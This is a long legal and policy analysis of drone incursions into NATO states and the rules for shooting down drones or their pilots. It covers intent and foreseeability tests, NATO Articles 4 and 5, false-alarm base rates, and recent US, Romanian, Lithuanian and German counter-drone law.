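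The word "against" suggests that force must have a target, as does the Oil Platforms judgment. The Court noted that whoever fired the missile, allegedly from more than 100 km away, could not have aimed it at that particular tanker, and that there was no evidence that Iran had laid its mines specifically to hit American ships. But the Court was discussing armed attacks, and the law could require a purpose for an armed attack without requiring one for a lesser use of force.

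Other scholars take firmer positions on whether intent matters. Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan see a strong case for an objective test, under which a state's reasons for acting do not matter. Christian Henderson considers intent essential. Erin Pobjie reads the ban on force as requiring the state at least to intend the action, but she finds that the text doesn't settle whether it must also intend the result. A state that deliberately launched an armed drone might therefore violate the ban even if the drone hit the wrong country.

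Governments' public statements give little evidence of how they interpret the law. When van Benthem and Schmitt wrote, shortly after Galați, no state had accused Russia of an illegal use of force there. Officials spoke of airspace violations and recklessness. That may reflect their legal opinion, or they may have wanted to avoid a term that would create pressure to fight.

A compromise, which Schmitt and Klonowska suggest for the Baltic incidents, would be to treat foreseeable harm as enough. They think it would be reasonable to say that Russia had used force against Latvia if it knew, or should have known, that its interference was likely to push armed drones into the country, and it neither took precautions nor warned anyone.

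Van Benthem and Schmitt are less sure. Russia knows that Ukrainian jamming sometimes deflects its drones towards Romania, so a foreseeability test might turn every Russian raid near the Danube into a use of force against Romania. Under the same test, Ukraine might also be using force against a neighbour when it fires air-defence missiles near their border to protect its own cities. One such missile crashed in Poland in 2022, and Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that this was "not Ukraine's fault".

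The test would work better if it considered what a state did about the risk as well as whether the state could foresee it. Ukraine often has no choice about where to intercept a missile, whereas Russia chooses to attack ports across the river from Romanian towns and could pick other targets or routes. If a state keeps taking an avoidable risk after its drones have repeatedly strayed, further incursions are no longer accidents in the ordinary sense.

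The dispute over intent matters mainly when a government wants to claim self-defence. Romania can demand compensation and take measures short of force without proving intent, because a violation of sovereignty is enough for both.

### What if the software chose the wrong depot?

Some commentators have suggested that onboard software directed the drone that hit the Latvian depot. Under this unproven theory, Russian jamming forced the drone to rely on image recognition, which misidentified the Latvian tanks as the Russian ones it was meant to find.

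In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They intended to destroy the aircraft they fired at. In the Latvian case, the Ukrainian crew wanted to destroy a depot in Russia and the Russian operators wanted to stop them, so if the software theory is right, nobody intended to hit the depot in Latvia.

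Under a strict purpose test, neither country used force against Latvia, although a warhead exploded there. Such a test would give states a reason to learn as little as possible about how their weapons behave when something goes wrong. Under a foreseeability test, investigators would ask whether Ukraine had checked what the software would do without satellite signals and whether it had limited where the drone could attack. A geographic limit would help but might not be enough, because a drone that cannot determine its position may not detect that it has left Russia.

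Russia and Ukraine had less excuse in May than in March. Several drones had strayed by then, so Russia knew its interference could send drones off course, and Ukraine knew this could happen to drones it sent past the Baltic border.

### Can small incidents add up?

A state that suffers 20 minor attacks may reasonably object if each is judged alone. The International Court of Justice has not ruled out counting them together. In the Nicaragua case, it considered whether cross-border raids might amount to an armed attack "singly or collectively", but it had too little information to decide. In the Oil Platforms case, it found that the incidents did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together.

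Counting incidents together makes the most sense when the same state deliberately carried out all of them as part of one campaign. If each incident were judged alone, an enemy could divide one large attack into many small ones and never face a lawful response. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because twenty stray drones may show that Russia is dangerously careless without showing that it decided to attack Romania.

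Earlier incidents can also affect how a government interprets the next one. Majcin argues that Russia's repeated violations are bringing the allies closer to the point where they could reasonably regard any intruding drone as an imminent threat. Schmitt also treats earlier incursions as context. This history is a good reason to fire sooner at the next drone, but not to strike Russia for the previous ones. A long series of harmless crossings might equally suggest that the next one will be harmless.

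### What each response requires

An ally can respond in several ways, and the legal conditions become stricter as the target shifts from the drone to the state responsible for it.

| Response | Legal condition | The three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down the drone | It entered without permission | Polish and allied jets did so over Poland |
| Closing a consulate | None | Romania did so after Galați |
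| Non-forcible countermeasures | The other state broke international law | Available against Russia if it caused the incursion |
| Striking the launch site | An armed attack is under way or imminent, and nothing less will stop it | Not justified on the public evidence |
| NATO consultations (Article 4) | An ally believes that it is under threat | Poland requested them; Romania did not after Galați |
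| NATO collective defence (Article 5) | An armed attack | Nobody invoked it |

Schmitt writes that a state may be able to shoot down an intruding drone to enforce its neutrality, as well as to control its airspace or defend itself. A neutral state has a right and a duty to use the means it has to keep out warring states' military aircraft. Switzerland shot down both Allied and Axis planes during the Second World War. A state's allies may help it on any of these three grounds if it agrees.

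Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but are permitted when used to make another state stop violating international law. They may not involve force. A country may close a consulate at any time, so it does not need another state's violation to justify doing so.

A strike on a launch site could be lawful after a more serious attack. Suppose 40 armed drones from Belarus destroyed aircraft and killed soldiers at a Polish base, and satellite images showed crews preparing 40 more. Poland could then attack the launch site to prevent the second wave. Belarus could not easily claim to be a bystander, because the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes a state letting another state use its territory for an attack.

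#### Articles 4 and 5

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets any ally call for consultations when it believes its security is under threat. It does not authorise or require force. Allies had used it nine times by late September 2025, and the last two requests came within two weeks of each other, from Poland and then Estonia. Between the two requests, the alliance launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences along its eastern border. NATO (2025) described the incursion into Estonia as part of a wider pattern of irresponsible Russian behaviour.

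Fordoński argues that Poland's request for consultations under Article 4 contradicts the view that it had suffered an armed attack, because the article deals with threats short of one. That inference is doubtful, because Turkey also requested Article 4 consultations in 2020, after air strikes in Syria had killed 33 of its soldiers.

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, but each ally decides for itself what help is necessary. The term "armed attack" comes from the UN Charter, and the allies can define it more narrowly than the Charter does but not more broadly. Fordoński cites a 1949 understanding that the attack must be grave enough to endanger international peace. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An ally can receive help without it, because the Charter already lets states defend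 one another on request.

### Does restraint invite more drones?

Braw describes NATO's dilemma after Galați. Doing nothing signals that enemies can hit its members as long as the damage is small, but hitting back risks a full-scale war. Vohs thinks restraint has already failed, because NATO's weak response to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 emboldened Russia and its limited response over Poland encouraged the flight into Estonia nine days later. But the response over Poland included NATO's first fire on Russian drones, so Russia may have been reacting to the use of force rather than to its limits, and the timing alone cannot settle which.

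ABC News' *Russia's escalating strikes in Ukraine increasingly spilling into NATO, Romania says* (2026) reports at least 23 violations of Romanian airspace in 2026 up to 17 August, compared with 18 from 2022 to the end of 2025. In the same period of 2026, Russia attacked Ukrainian targets near the border 54 times, up from 28 in all of 2025. Romania found drones or fragments on its territory 27 times, up from 16.

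That is one find for every 1.75 nearby attacks in 2025 and one for every 2 in 2026. If restraint had encouraged Russia to aim at Romania, we would expect finds per attack to have risen, but they fell. The comparison does not account for the size of each raid, and restraint may still have made Russia more willing to attack so close to the border. But the figures support the Romanian defence ministry's statement that it cannot conclude Russia is deliberately targeting places in the country.

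Fear of war is a good reason not to bomb Russian launch sites but a much weaker reason not to shoot down drones, since governments seldom retaliate for losing one. Romania shot down three drones in three days in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone* (2026), and there is no public sign that Russia responded with force. Gordon Davis, a retired American general and former NATO official, told CEPA, a Washington research institute, that all allies should consider a policy of shooting down any Russian drone that enters their airspace, armed or not.

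Hitting the drone is often the harder problem. In November, NATO jets twice failed to shoot one down over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Van den Berg and Stijnman point out that the allies cannot keep firing million-dollar missiles at drones that cost between $10,000 and $70,000. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Newsday, warns that Russia can learn from each interception how fast NATO reacts, but adds that ignoring intruders invites worse violations.

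NATO's language has become sharper. In August 2026 the allies said that the latest violations showed Russia's "increasing tolerance for risk", according to *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026). Großwald's *Signal No. 122 · Tolerance for Risk, Article 4 Unused* noted that no ally publicly invoked Article 4 at the time. Van den Berg and Stijnman had warned a year earlier that strong words without matching action make deterrence less credible.

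On 20 November, three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland. Sikorski then asked the allies to consider destroying such threats before they land, including by shooting them down over Ukraine, as Ukraine had proposed. Rutte said there was "no consensus" for this (ABC News, *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land*, 2026). The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, backed Poland's right to do it (Katola, *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right*, 2026).

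The proposal for Polish batteries to shoot down missiles over Ukraine has a stronger legal basis than a strike on Russia in response to an incursion. Ukraine is the victim of an armed attack and may ask other states to help defend it, so Poland would not have to prove that a missile was heading for Polish territory. The military risk is greater than when intercepting missiles over Poland, because the batteries would be helping to defend Ukraine. Russia could then argue that the law of armed conflict made the batteries lawful targets, even though attacking them would be a further violation of the UN Charter.

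## When may soldiers or police shoot at a drone or its pilot outside war?

Outside war, soldiers and police may bring down a drone if national law gives them the power and leaving it in the air would be more dangerous than bringing it down. They may shoot to kill its pilot only to stop an imminent threat to life that nothing less will stop. Few drones in peacetime are hostile, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. In February 2026, American soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the US border agency.

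### Bringing down the machine

A drone can be dangerous even if its pilot means no harm. Kurtpınar and Scott mention an airliner that passed 50 metres above a large quadcopter near Katowice, in Poland. Police who can safely stop such a drone have good reason to do so, whatever the pilot intended.

The safest method is usually to take over the drone's controls and land it. Nobody gets hit, and investigators get the drone intact. But this works only if the police have equipment that can break into that model's control link.

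Jamming works on more models, but the result is hard to predict because a jammed drone may fall or fly back to its starting point, depending on its programming. If it carries a bomb and falls on a queue outside a stadium, the police may have caused the harm they wanted to prevent. Jamming can also disrupt other wireless equipment nearby, and it doesn't stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or by its own software.

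Nets and small interceptor drones can catch or ram an intruding drone, though debris may still fall on somebody. Guns add the danger of stray bullets, which can kill a person a kilometre or more away. Funk and Toropin (2026) note in the Associated Press report *Our heads are exploding* that gun systems are more common on battlefields than in domestic use. Lasers fire no bullets, but a beam that misses keeps going and could injure the eyes of an aircraft's crew. Missiles are more dangerous still over a town, as the damaged house in Poland suggests.

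The right choice therefore depends on what is below the drone. Police might shoot down a drone over a ploughed field, but if it is hovering over a market, they might clear people away first. If it is about to drop a grenade on the market, they may have to shoot and accept the risk from falling debris.

### Shooting the pilot

Under the UN's Basic Principles, police may fire at a person, even without intending to kill, only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a few similarly grave dangers, and only if gentler means are not enough. Officers must normally identify themselves and give a warning first, unless that would put somebody at serious risk or would clearly be pointless.

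An officer may shoot a drone pilot only with good reason to believe that the drone can kill, that the pilot is about to use it to kill, and that shooting him would prevent this. The last condition may not be met, because a drone can keep flying after its pilot is dead. If its software has already locked onto a target, shooting the pilot saves nobody and is therefore unlawful. If he still has to steer the drone or press a button to release a grenade, the shot might save lives, though the drone could also fall on people below. An officer close enough to grab the controller should do that instead.

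The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, believing that they could set off a car bomb by remote control. None was carrying a detonator, and their car in Gibraltar contained no bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they needed to shoot. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts and had not stopped the suspects at the border.

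A control room makes much the same mistake if it tells an officer "armed drone" when it has only a sensor alarm. The officer who shoots may have a defence, but the state may still be responsible for the death.

American constitutional law is somewhat more permissive. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may use deadly force, even against a fleeing suspect, if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Somebody using a drone to film a prison yard or carry cigarettes over its wall does not meet that standard.

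Police may also identify the wrong person as the pilot, and money can't make up for killing that person the way it can partly make up for a wrongful arrest. In December 2018, reports of drones shut Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, for more than a day. Police arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it, held them for about 36 hours and later paid them £200,000. The police chief acknowledged that some of the reported drones may have been the force's own.

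### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Soldiers act under rules of engagement, which are orders about when they may use force. Under the American standing rules, issued in 2005, they may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, so soldiers may fire before the other side does. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. NATO's definition of hostile intent is more explicit about evidence, requiring both the capability to attack and some indication that an attack is intended.

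These military rules are broader than police law. A warship's crew may destroy a drone that threatens the ship's radar, even if nobody is near the radar, whereas a police officer may not kill somebody merely to save equipment. The military rules also give commanders more room to judge how imminent an attack must be.

American troops who guard bases in the United States generally follow rules on the use of force that treat deadly force as a last resort. These rules also allow deadly force to protect some especially dangerous or vital property, such as nuclear weapons, which goes beyond the UN's principles. Air defence missions over the United States follow the standing rules of engagement instead. Whatever their orders say, soldiers doing police work remain bound by their country's human rights obligations.

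A government can also try to avoid the peacetime standard by declaring that it is at war. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If that were right, American soldiers could lawfully kill some cartel members, perhaps including drone pilots, without waiting for an imminent threat. Many lawyers reject the claim because smuggling drugs is a crime, not sustained fighting between armed forces. In their view, a cartel lookout who flies a camera drone is a criminal suspect whom police should arrest.

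### What counts as evidence of an attack?

Soldiers must infer a drone pilot's intentions from what they can see. A sign of hostile intent is useful if it is much more common among attackers than among everyone else.

| Sign | Why it suggests an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The drone may be carrying a weapon | A parcel, a lamp or a large camera |
| Course | It is heading straight for people or a building | It is flying home after losing its signal |
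| Speed | Some attack drones make a fast final dive | Hobbyists race fast drones |
| Protected site | Attackers choose valuable targets | Photographers like them too, and some owners do not know the rules |
| Ignored warnings | The pilot refuses to leave | The pilot never received the warning |

A visible grenade is by far the strongest sign of a planned attack, while flying in a forbidden place is one of the weakest. Kurtpınar and Scott cite a study of the airspace around Riga, Latvia's capital, in which 91 per cent of the recorded drone flights were above the legal height. When nearly everyone breaks a rule, a violation is very weak evidence that someone is planning an attack.

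A pilot who does not respond to a warning may not have received it. He is unlikely to hear a loudspeaker at the fence from two kilometres away. A message sent through the control link may reach him, but not if the link has failed. Failure to respond therefore counts for more when there is evidence that he received the warning, for example if the drone stopped and then resumed its approach.

Signs of an attack are also stronger evidence in combination. A drone that carries a cylinder, dives towards a parade and keeps coming after its pilot has answered a warning is very probably attacking. One that hovers over a naval base for the third night in a row is more likely to be spying. Its behaviour may justify bringing it down, but is poor evidence that it is about to kill anyone.

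### Why most peacetime alarms are false

Suppose a city has a detector that flags 95 per cent of hostile drones and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 100,000 drones fly over the city and one in 1,000 is hostile, the detector flags 95 of the 100 hostile drones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are correct.

Now suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, stands near a front line where half the drones are hostile. It flags 47,500 hostile drones and 2,500 harmless ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right.

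If *p* is the share of drones that are hostile, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The table shows the results for 100,000 drones.

| Share of drones that are hostile | Hostile drones flagged | Harmless drones flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
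| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

For 95 per cent of the drones it flags over the peaceful city to be hostile, the detector would have to flag only one harmless drone in 20,000, instead of one in 20. An easier solution is to check again. If a camera operator is as accurate as the detector and their mistakes are unrelated, a drone that both flag is hostile about 27 per cent of the time. A third check of the same kind raises this to 87 per cent, but requiring all three to agree would let 14 of the 100 hostile drones through. In practice, checks also tend to share mistakes, because an object that looks like a drone on radar may also look like one on camera.

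Near the front, it makes sense to fire on a single alarm unless the drone may be friendly. Over the city, an alarm is mainly a reason to look again, though it could still justify destroying a drone over empty ground. If each hostile drone would kill ten people, shooting down 100 flagged drones would save about 20 lives and destroy 98 harmless drones. Shooting the pilots on the same evidence would kill about 53 harmless people for every attacker.

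Peacetime appears to be closer to the first row of the table than the last. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* reports more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American World Cup venues by 20 June 2026, nine days after the tournament began. Even if one of those drones had carried a bomb, only about 3 per cent of the imaginary detector's alarms would have been right. People are not reliable detectors either. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones in New Jersey and nearby states and got about 100 leads from them. Officials concluded that the sightings included lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

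The result also depends on what "hostile" means. According to Funk and Toropin, officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern US border in the last six months of 2024. Cartels routinely use drones there to carry drugs and watch border agents. If "hostile" includes smuggling and spying, a large share of the 27,000 may qualify and most alarms could be right, but very few of the drones would qualify if it means an imminent attack on a person. An alarm can therefore be reliable enough to justify seizing a smuggler's drone while providing almost no justification for shooting the smuggler.

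### American powers since late 2025

American law long made it hard even for police to stop a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) explains that jamming or destroying one could break federal laws on communications, computer hacking and aircraft sabotage. In 2018, Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security when they protected certain sites. The annual defence act of December 2025 broadened their powers, letting them act when "necessary to enforce the law, protect the public" or counter a credible threat to a protected site. The law-enforcement ground does not require any danger. These powers last until September 2031.

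The same act lets trained state and local police bring down drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Officers must determine from all the circumstances that there is a credible threat, and respond proportionately. They must also complete a two-week FBI course. By 1 July, the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies.

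The notice and approval requirements suit planned events much better than unexpected threats. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a police force must normally give 30 days' notice of an operation to bring down drones, and must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its equipment. Prisons and other permanent sites can get approval for up to a year. Officers certified only to detect drones may not bring one down even in an emergency. If one of them shot down a drone that was about to drop a grenade on a crowd, a prosecutor would probably not charge the officer, but the rule would provide no legal protection.

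The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* allows the U.S. military, until the end of 2030, to take control of a drone that threatens a designated site in the United States or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. Military guidance must require troops to consider the risk of injury and, when practicable, to warn the operator first. The statute authorises force against the drone and its equipment, but not against the person flying it.

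Four changes since then have made the military's powers easier to use:

- **December 2025.** New Pentagon guidance removed the old limit at a base's fence and made unauthorised surveillance of a designated site a threat in itself. The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* says that commanders may judge threats by the "totality of circumstances".
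- **2 October 2026.** A Pentagon memo told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as a risk. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The memo did not change the rules on when troops may fire.
- **16 October 2026.** The government temporarily banned unauthorised drones within one nautical mile (1.9 km) north of the Mexican border, up to 400 feet (122 metres). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that troops "will shoot down any cartel drone that threatens America's sovereignty", according to Newsroom America's *DHS, DOT and Department of War Impose Drone Flight Restriction* (2026).
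- **9 November 2026.** Five departments agreed on a shared process for testing and deploying counter-drone technology, as Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) describes. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, links the agreement to a recent surge of drones over sensitive sites.

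The border ban could make alarms more reliable, because if law-abiding owners stay away, a larger share of the remaining drones will belong to smugglers. But a farmer who flies a drone without having read the notice will still look like an intruder, and breaking a flight restriction is not evidence of an attack. The November agreement should improve coordination, but only Congress can give the departments new powers to shoot.

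### Romania, Lithuania and Germany

Romania's law, in force since 2025, lets its forces destroy drones that enter its airspace illegally. Kulakova's *Romania Proposes Law to Allow Downing of Drones Violating Its Airspace* describes the defence ministry's original draft, under which forces would first locate and identify the aircraft, then try to contact it, intercept it and fire warning shots. They would destroy a drone only as a last resort. These steps come from the practice for crewed aircraft, and warning shots especially make little sense for a drone. Romanian pilots had legal authority to fire over Galați but held their fire because a shot would not have been safe.

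In September 2025, soon after Russian drones had flown into Poland, Lithuania's parliament widened the army's powers to let it shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace. This rule is simpler to apply at night than one that requires soldiers to establish what a drone is carrying, but the risk is that it also covers smugglers' drones. A month later, balloons carrying cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly closed Vilnius airport, and the government said it would shoot those down too.

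Germany has had more trouble because its constitution restricts what soldiers may do at home. In 2006, its Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, but that this objection does not apply to an aircraft carrying nobody or only the attackers. That left a dispute about whether soldiers or police should do the shooting.

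Under the older German law, soldiers helping the police could force an aircraft away, threaten to use force or fire warning shots, but not shoot it down. In January 2025, the outgoing cabinet approved a bill to change this, but it lapsed after the February election. In November, the new cabinet approved another bill, which would let soldiers use weapons against drones to prevent an especially serious disaster when the police cannot cope alone. This threshold is higher than Lithuania's, and a camera drone over a barracks would rarely meet it.

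### Two laser shots in Texas

Around 9 February 2026, American border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a laser lent by the Pentagon at what they took for a cartel drone. An unnamed official told NPR (2026) that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) cites two sources who said the laser had brought something down; one said it was a balloon. However, Funk and Toropin reported two weeks later that the laser had hit nothing. The balloon account is more likely, but its sources are anonymous.

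Nobody had coordinated the shot with the FAA, which manages civilian airspace. The FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso for ten days, then reopened it within hours. Airlines had to cancel flights to the city, which has nearly 700,000 people.

There is no serious doubt about the second mistake. On 25 or 26 February, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km from El Paso. It belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the agency that had fired the first shot. American officials confirmed this to The War Zone (*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). The government said the drone had been in military airspace, far from towns and airliners. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, according to Reuters (2026).

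Neither mistake hurt anyone. The second is more troubling because the soldiers could have avoided it if they had known where their own government's drones were flying, even without a better camera. The Pentagon's December guidance had already authorised its forces to share tracking data with Homeland Security, the border agency's parent department.

The agencies then did some of the safety work they should have done first. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that they arranged tests for March. In April the FAA concluded that the lasers did not increase the risk to the flying public. *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) adds that this finding depended on proper controls. The resulting agreement approved some uses in advance, so the FAA would have less need to close airspace in a hurry.

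Soldiers used a laser at the border again on 25 and 26 August, disabling three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials did not at first say whether the drones had been over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). The location matters because the American statute covers sites in the United States, while a shot into Mexican airspace also needs a justification under international law.

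### Should they be allowed to fire sooner?

The strongest argument for faster authority is that drones leave little time. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. If a commander may act only once it crosses the fence, he or she may have only those 20 seconds. Moving the limit out to three kilometres gives more than three minutes. A wider perimeter can therefore reduce mistakes if the commander uses the extra time to check, and not just to shoot sooner.

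Slow or confusing rules have also let intruders fly freely. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew near Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 days, and the military did not shoot them down because they did not seem to pose an imminent threat. Task & Purpose describes a report that found base leaders were unsure which sites they were allowed to defend. Clearer rules would help reduce this confusion without lowering the standard of evidence.

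Waiting to fire can also lead to deaths. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Officials first suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. If so, the defenders again failed to tell friend from enemy, and permission to fire faster would not have solved that problem.

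Supporters of the border lasers can cite military officials' statements, reported in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, that the system brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone flights there fell by three quarters. Smugglers who keep losing drones may well fly fewer of them, but they may also have moved or paused their flights. The 75% figure comes from the military itself and covers a very short period. It also doesn't show how many of the 11 drones were dangerous.

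How quickly soldiers may fire should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A local commander can reasonably have standing permission to destroy an intruding drone over an empty stretch of border if no aircraft are nearby and he has a current list of friendly drones. Over a city, he should have to call air traffic control and get a second identification before firing, unless an attack is seconds away.

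None of this supports giving anyone faster authority to shoot pilots, because soldiers or police can usually watch, surround or arrest a pilot on the ground. The officer who finds him can also see whether he is holding a controller.

Better figures would help settle how much freedom commanders should have to act against drones. American law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly report on whether its forces destroyed drones "properly or improperly". If those reports include near misses and cases where forces mistakenly fired at party balloons, outsiders will be able to compare the number of mistakes with the number of real threats stopped.
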